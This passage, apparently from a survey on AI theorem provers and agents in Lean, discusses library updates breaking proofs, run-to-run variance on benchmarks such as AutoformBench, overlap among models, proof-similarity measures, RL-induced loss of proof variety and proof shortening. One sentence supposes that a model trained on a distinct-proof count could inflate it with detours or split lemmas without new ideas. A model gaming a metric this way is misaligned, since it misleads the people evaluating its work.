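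These are shares of errors, not of failed theorems, so they don't show how many proofs the Gemini models lost to import errors. But Lean can't check a proof properly without its imports, so a bad import can use up one of the agent's 50 rounds without giving any feedback on the mathematics. The Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models, and import errors are probably one of several reasons.

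An agent can easily work around this weakness by importing all of Mathlib at the start, as h1 does. Importing everything doesn't help when the model uses a lemma's old name, so the agent also needs a search tool that covers the installed version. In AutoformBench, Arnal and colleagues set up Loogle to search the version of Mathlib that each task uses.

Library updates can therefore affect general-purpose models too, even if these models cope better than trained provers. An agent that uses an old name can look up the new one and correct its proof. A prover that writes its proof without feedback cannot do this, and if its training data are old, it may repeat the same mistake in further attempts.

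A new version of Mathlib can also make a theorem easier to prove. Yuan and colleagues wrote Lean statements for only 298 of their 321 problems, because Mathlib lacked definitions or results needed for the others, such as the Bishop–Gromov inequality on the volumes of balls in curved spaces. Most proofs that agents found on the benchmark were short, and only seven of Codex's used a chain of three or more intermediate results. If a later version of Mathlib adds the one lemma that such a short proof needs, an agent's score can rise even though the agent hasn't improved. Arnal and colleagues prevent this by fixing the versions of Lean and Mathlib for all 341 tasks.

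### Keeping finished proofs working

A finished proof remains valid in the versions of Lean and Mathlib that checked it, and a project can record those versions and keep using them. But the proof may break when someone moves it to newer versions to use it alongside newer work. For example, the one-line proof `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]` would break if Mathlib removed the name `sq_nonneg`, although the mathematics would be unchanged. It could also break if a new version of `nlinarith` searched in a different order and ran out of time.

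Long proofs are more likely to break when the library changes. If an update changes 1% of the library results that people use, a proof that cites five of them has about a 95% chance of avoiding every change, and one that cites 100 has about a 37% chance. This assumes that the changes are independent and that each one breaks every proof that uses it. In practice, Mathlib often keeps an old name working for a while, which gives people time to switch. The risk still matters for AI-written proofs, which often run to hundreds of lines. Arnal and colleagues caution that acceptance by the kernel doesn't show that code is well organised or maintainable enough for a library like Mathlib.

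Repairing a proof after an update suits a refinement loop, because the agent has the failed proof, Lean's error messages and an argument that worked before. The available evidence is indirect, since it comes from agents writing new proofs. When Yuan and colleagues let models revise their proofs for up to three turns, without increasing the total number of proofs they could write, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 9.1% to 13.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 5.0% to 7.5%. The feedback helped most with local errors. Many of the remaining failures came from unresolved goals and misapplied theorems.

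By analogy, an agent should usually be able to replace a renamed lemma, but a changed definition may require a new argument. A benchmark normally checks each proof only once, in the library version the agent wrote it for, so its score doesn't show how many proofs would still check after an update or how much effort the repairs would take.

### Repeating the same run

Two agents' results on AutoformBench barely changed between runs. Arnal and colleagues ran each agent three times on 72 tasks drawn from all 24 sources, and each had the same outcome in all three runs on 69 of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 42 tasks every time and failed 27 every time, while Gemini 3.7 Flash consistently solved 36 and failed 33.

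Chance plays a larger part on open problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues report high variance in AlphaProof Nexus's searches and in its cost per problem. The success rates for Erdős problem 125 imply that about one in 100 attempts by the basic agent found a proof. If that is the true rate, a new set of 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of including a success, so the basic agent could easily have solved eight problems instead of nine in a repeat of the experiment. The full agent's 50% success rate on this problem comes from ten attempts, so its true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%.

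Both patterns are consistent with a calculation. If an agent has probability s of proving a theorem in one run, the chance that three independent runs don't all have the same outcome is 3s(1 − s).

| Chance of success in one run | Chance of mixed results in three runs | Gain from three runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| 10% | 27% | 17 points |
| 50% | 75% | 38 points |
| 90% | 27% | 10 points |
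| 99% | 3% | 1 point |

Repeating runs matters most on tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 60% of the 72 tasks in each run. If it had had a 60% chance on every task, it would have solved about 52 of them in some runs but not in others. Only three tasks had such mixed results, so on nearly every task the agent was either almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail with that budget.

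Long runs push tasks towards these extremes because each run contains many tries. If an agent has 50 independent rounds, a 10% chance of finishing the proof in each round gives a 99.5% chance over the whole run, while a 0.1% chance gives only 5%. Real rounds are not independent, but the effect is similar.

Provers that write one proof per attempt gain much more from repeated attempts than agents do, since agents can already try many proofs within a single run. In Olejniczak and colleagues' tests, 32 attempts instead of one raised Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's success rate on the original miniF2F test problems from 58.9% to 77.5%. On the AutoformBench tasks, three runs of either agent together solved only one more task than its best single run. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks and the numbers of attempts differ.

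The nine Erdős problems in the AlphaProof Nexus comparison were probably near the edge of the system's ability, because they were the only ones it had solved out of 353. A large search over very hard problems can solve several that the agent would usually fail to solve. If the agent has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems, one pass solves two on average, and ten passes solve about 18. But if two problems are easy and the other 98 are out of reach, the first pass also solves two and later passes add nothing.

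A single pass can't distinguish these cases. GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts on the *FrontierMath Erdős* conjectures look more like the second case, since it settled two of them every time and never settled 56 others.

The AutoformBench repeats also help interpret small score differences on its leaderboard, where each model has only one run per task. If the proportion of uncertain tasks is the same across the whole benchmark, a model could pass or fail about 14 of the 341 by chance, and a second run would typically change its total by about two. On that basis, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash are effectively tied at 181, 180 and 179, while Claude Opus 5's ten-task lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is probably not luck. This assumes that the other models are as consistent as the two that Arnal and colleagues tested, and a different selection of theorems could still change the order.

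Changing the harness seems to affect the outcome more than repeating a run. Arnal and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on all 341 tasks in both their own harness and Claude Code. It solved 211 in their harness and 218 in Claude Code, but the outcomes differed on 33 tasks, or about 10%. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness differed on about 3% of tasks. Of the 33 tasks where Opus 5's outcomes differed, it solved 20 only in Claude Code. In 18 of those 20, it had taken the same mathematical approach in the other harness but stopped before finishing the proof.

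## Do different models find different proofs?

Models can differ in which theorems they prove and in how they prove the same theorem. With the same tools and budget, a stronger current model usually proves nearly every theorem that a weaker one does. It is harder to say how much their proofs of the same theorem differ, partly because there is no agreed way to measure the difference between two proofs.

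### Overlap among nine models

Of the 341 tasks in AutoformBench, 129 were solved by all nine models, 59 by none, and the other 153 by some but not all. If each model had kept its overall success rate but solved a random set of tasks, only about one task would have been solved by all nine, and nearly every task would have been solved by at least one. So the same tasks tend to be hard for every model.

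Arnal and colleagues also compared the models in pairs. In 30 of the 36 pairs, the higher-scoring model solved at least 95% of the tasks that the lower-scoring one solved. In the median pair, the lower-scoring model solved only two tasks that the other missed. Chance could produce a difference that small, since even two runs of the same model disagree on a few tasks.

GPT-6 Astra solved 66 tasks that no other model solved, and it missed only one that another model solved. The other eight models, including Claude Opus 5, solved 216 tasks between them. Opus 5 alone solved 211 of these with an eighth of their combined budget. Running Opus 5 in a second harness added more solved tasks than the seven other models did. Its runs in Claude Code and in Arnal and colleagues' own harness solved 231 tasks between them.

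Arnal and colleagues found little evidence that models specialise in particular fields of mathematics. However, all nine models used the same tools, and every field requires skill in building missing theory. Models might differ more on problems that depend on one unusual idea.

### Mixing models or buying more attempts

Suppose a budget covers 260 attempts at a theorem. We could give all of them to model A, or give 130 each to models A and B. For any one theorem, splitting the attempts is better only if B has a higher chance of success per attempt than A. Nobody knows these chances in advance, so the decision depends on how often each of the following cases comes up.

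| Chance per attempt | 260 attempts by A | 130 attempts by each |
|---|---|---|
| A 5%, B 0% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| A 0.5%, B 0% | 73% | 48% |
| A 0.1%, B 2% | 23% | 94% |

Sharing attempts between A and B does almost no harm on theorems that are easy for A, and it helps a lot on theorems that suit B. It hurts on the theorems in the middle row, where A would still benefit from the extra attempts. Sharing therefore works best when more attempts no longer improve A's results and B has different strengths.

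Both conditions seem to have held for Prover Agent. When Baba and colleagues sampled proofs without revision, the success rate levelled off after about 80 attempts, so either prover alone gained little from the later attempts in a budget of 260. The agent solved about four more miniF2F problems when it split the budget between its two trained provers than when it used only the better one.

Liu and colleagues' system, which uses a judge to compare failed proofs, combines more dissimilar models. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, makes good use of a project's definitions but often writes invalid tactics. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a small model trained to write proofs, writes better Lean but uses the surrounding project less well. On theorems from seven Lean projects, the system's success rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than the two models' average at pass@32, with 21.9% fewer model calls.

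That figure exaggerates the benefit of mixing models. It compares the system with the average of the two models rather than the better one, and the system also revises failed proofs and tries standard automatic tactics before calling any model. Those tactics accounted for 28% of the theorems it proved. Without them, the system proved 60.7%, while the trained prover alone proved 51.7%. Pooling proofs from both models without revising them gives a cleaner comparison. On Carleson, a project about Fourier series, the pool levelled off at 50% after about 16 calls, while the two models alone reached 40% and 46% with 32 calls each.

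Part of the benefit of a second model may come from starting fresh. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on proofs in very small logical languages. When shown faulty inferences from their own proofs in isolation, the models often rejected them. In a new conversation, the same model could therefore catch some of the errors that a second model would catch.

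When one model is clearly stronger, as GPT-6 Astra was on AutoformBench, adding a weaker one can't raise the success rate much, but it may save money. A cheap model could try every task first and leave its failures to the expensive one. If the expensive model costs the same on every task, this saves money whenever the cheap model's success rate is higher than its cost as a fraction of the expensive model's. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 53% of the tasks, and on tasks that every model solved it typically cost about 37% as much as GPT-6 Astra, which suggests a saving. The real saving would be smaller, and could disappear, because the leftover tasks are the more expensive ones and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would already have spent money failing at them.

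### Measuring the distance between two proofs

Here are two more proofs that "p and q" implies "q and p".

```lean
theorem swap_direct (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

theorem swap_cited (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := And.symm
```

`swap_direct` and the four-line tactic proof of `and_swap` differ in text, but Lean builds the same proof term for both. `swap_cited` has a different term because it cites `And.symm`, a library lemma that states the same fact. Someone comparing the texts would count three proofs, while someone comparing the terms or the lemmas cited would count two. A mathematician would probably count one, since the library's proof of `And.symm` also swaps the halves.

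Lean's kernel treats all three proofs as equal, but under a rule called proof irrelevance, any two proofs of the same proposition are equal by definition, whatever they contain. The kernel therefore can't help distinguish a new argument from a rewrite.

*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) tests 19 measures of proof similarity on proofs that there are infinitely many primes, to find out which measures agree with mathematicians' intuition. Euclid's proof multiplies the primes on a finite list and adds one. No prime factor of the result can be on the list. A rewritten version puts the same argument in a separate lemma. Goldbach's proof uses the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, no two of which share a prime factor. Furstenberg's uses topology, the study of open and closed sets. The table gives the similarity of each proof to Euclid's, where 1 means identical.

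| What the measure compares | Euclid rewritten | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof term as written | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Proof term after simplification | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Everything the proof depends on | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| The missing prime it produces | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

When the proofs are compared as written, the rewrite of Euclid's proof looks as different from the original as Furstenberg's topological proof does. Simplification unfolds the rewrite's extra lemma and makes the two versions of Euclid's proof identical, but it leaves Furstenberg's proof slightly closer to Euclid's than Goldbach's is. Only the third row gives the order Nikolaou expected. It counts the lemmas and basic axioms that each proof depends on, directly or through other lemmas. Euclid's proof depends on 13 of these and Goldbach's on 17. They share 9 of the 21 in total, an overlap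 of 0.43.

The last row treats each proof as a procedure that takes a finite list of primes and returns a prime missing from it. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, Euclid's proof gives 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 211, which is prime. Furstenberg's also gives 211, while Goldbach's gives 17. Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs agreed on all 1,024 lists that Nikolaou tried, so Furstenberg's topological proof implicitly contains Euclid's construction. But a different, valid way of carrying out one lemma in Furstenberg's proof reduced the agreement to zero.

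Nikolaou then compared 19 Lean proofs of three theorems. The measures based on dependencies again did best, but they can give misleading scores when a proof cites a library result. A proof that cites Mathlib's own version of Euclid's argument scored 0.66 for similarity to Euclid's proof, lower than Goldbach's proof at 0.88. Dependencies can also hide circularity. One proof looks independent of Euclid's because it uses the fact that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … over the primes grows without limit, but Mathlib's proof of that fact relies, through a long chain of lemmas, on there being infinitely many primes. These tests all depend on Nikolaou's own judgement of which proofs are alike, because no panel of mathematicians has rated the proofs yet.

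Nikolaou proposes evaluating provers by reporting distinct-proof@k, the number of different proofs among k samples, alongside pass@k. Suppose Lean accepts 20 of 32 samples, and 18 of those 20 are rewrites of Euclid's proof and the other two of Goldbach's. The theorem counts as solved under pass@32, and distinct-proof@32 is 2. The count depends on how one measures the difference between two proofs and how large that difference must be for them to count as distinct. Training on this count would also be risky, because a model could raise it by adding detours or splitting lemmas without finding a new idea.

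There is still little direct evidence of how different models prove the same theorem. On the 129 AutoformBench tasks that all nine models solved, GPT-6 Astra typically added 59% as many lines of Lean as the median model. Its proofs were usually shorter, but they may have used the same arguments as the other models' proofs.

### How training narrows a prover's output

Reinforcement learning rewards a prover for any proof that Lean accepts, so a model that always writes the same correct proof gets the same reward as one that can write five different ones. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of variety in proofs to how this training measures the model's distance from its target.

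They take as the ideal target the original model with all its wrong proofs filtered out. Suppose the original model writes proof A 6% of the time, B 3% and C 1%, and writes a wrong proof in the other 90% of attempts. The target then writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. If π(y) is the trained model's probability of writing proof y and p(y) is the target's, there are two common ways to measure the distance between them:

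reverse KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / p(y))

forward KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / π(y))

| Trained model | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| always writes A | 0.51 | infinite |
| writes A, B and C in the right proportions half the time, wrong proofs otherwise | infinite | 0.69 |

Reverse KL heavily penalises wrong proofs but only mildly penalises the loss of B and C, while forward KL does the opposite. Both are zero when the model matches the target exactly, but training only gets the model close, so the choice between them matters. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, minimises the reverse KL to a softened version of this target. Some developers drop the penalty, and then nothing in the training objective discourages the model from losing B and C.

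Kruszewski and colleagues' method, α-DPG, has a parameter α that moves between forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1. They trained a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on about 10,000 Lean problems and tested it on 200 others. Training with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, raised pass@1 well above the original model's, but the original model scored higher by pass@16. After GRPO training, the model solved many problems more easily but could no longer solve others within 256 attempts. On one problem, all 16 proofs it sampled were identical.

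With α = 0.25, the new method gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods tested and still improved on the original model's pass@1. With α close to 1, it roughly matched the pass@1 of ordinary reinforcement learning. No setting was best at every number of attempts. Models whose proofs used more varied tactics and lemmas generally did better at pass@256 and worse at pass@1, so the right setting depends on how many attempts the user can run.

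### Restoring variety without retraining

Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, studied a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 trained with reinforcement learning. The model generated 64 proofs for each miniF2F test problem. For about half the problems, all 64 began with the same tactic, and the median problem had two different openings. Burton then forced variety by starting each proof with one of 15 options, such as `intro`, `simp` or `norm_num`, sometimes with a short hint in English. The table shows how many of the 244 problems the model solved.

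| Attempts per problem | Ordinary sampling | Forced openings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38 | 55 |
| 32 | 42 | 58 |
| 64 | 42 | 60 |

With ordinary sampling, doubling the attempts from 32 to 64 solved no more problems, although Burton ran this comparison only once. At 16 attempts, forced openings increased the number of problems solved in all three repeats, by an average of 12. Varying the prompt was not enough by itself, since rewording the instruction left the total at 38 and adding meaningless comments lowered it to 25. Other small provers solved most of the extra problems without help, so the forced openings did little to extend what provers can do.

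Burton's evidence that reinforcement learning caused the narrowing is weaker. Burton compares the trained model with a base version that proved nothing, so there was no variety to lose. Burton also leaves out the intermediate version, trained on Lean code, that Kruszewski and colleagues used, and their before-and-after test is more convincing. Goedel-Prover, which was trained without reinforcement learning, also solved no more problems with 32 attempts than with 16, and it solved ten fewer on average with forced openings. Burton concedes that the openings may simply help weak provers more than strong ones.

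3D-Prover had applied a similar idea to tactic search in 2024. To reduce near-duplicate proposals, it kept a set of tactics at each state that were both promising and different in their predicted effects. Agents have less need of such methods because Lean's error messages can lead the model to change its approach. Burton didn't test agents, so it is unknown how much of the narrowing remains in them.

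### How much shorter can a proof get?

A verified proof may be far longer than necessary. In the Lean Refactor Arena, a 2026 competition, entrants rewrite existing proofs to be shorter and quicker to check, spending at most $3 per proof on model calls. *Par for the Proof* (Rao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol proposes rewrites and Lean measures each one. The entry cut 60 proofs from a total of 85,453 tokens to 11,356, where a token is roughly a name or symbol in Lean's syntax. The work Lean does to process the proofs also fell by 92%, so the rewrites didn't shorten the proofs merely by replacing explicit steps with slow automatic tactics.

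The most extreme case is a 1964 Putnam problem about a collection of subsets of an n-element set. Every two subsets in the collection overlap, and no other subset overlaps all of them. The task is to prove that the collection has 2ⁿ⁻¹ members. For n = 3, the four subsets that contain a particular element form such a collection. The original proof had 1,754 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol shortened it to 27 by applying a Mathlib theorem about such collections, which left only a little arithmetic.

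The library already contained most of the argument in the long version. Together, the ten Putnam proofs shrank by 97%, while ten from CSLib, a computer science library, shrank by 70%. Useless steps account for much less of the length. Rao and colleagues also wrote a program that deletes unneeded steps and replaces groups of tactics with shorter ones. On 15 practice problems, the program alone raised the competition score from 33 to 44 out of 100, while the full system reached about 92. Large reductions usually required a different argument or a better lemma.

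However, not all of a proof's length is redundant. A few of the 60 proofs were only 4 to 12 tokens long to begin with, and the system could barely improve them. In AutoformBench, GPT-6 Astra's longest solutions were mostly for tasks that few other models solved, with a correlation of −0.84 between solution length and the number of models that solved the task. Shorter proofs aren't necessarily easier to understand either, since a reader may learn less from a proof that cites one powerful theorem than from a longer one that gives the argument.

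Repeated runs of Rao and colleagues' system ended with quite different texts, with an average token similarity of 0.42, but nearly the same scores. The runs may still have found the same arguments, since one argument can be written in very different ways. Picking the best proof from several runs added only about half a point. Forcing the model to try different kinds of proof lowered the score by 1.2 points, and two attempts at $1.50 each did worse than one at $3, because the model had less money left to refine its best proof.
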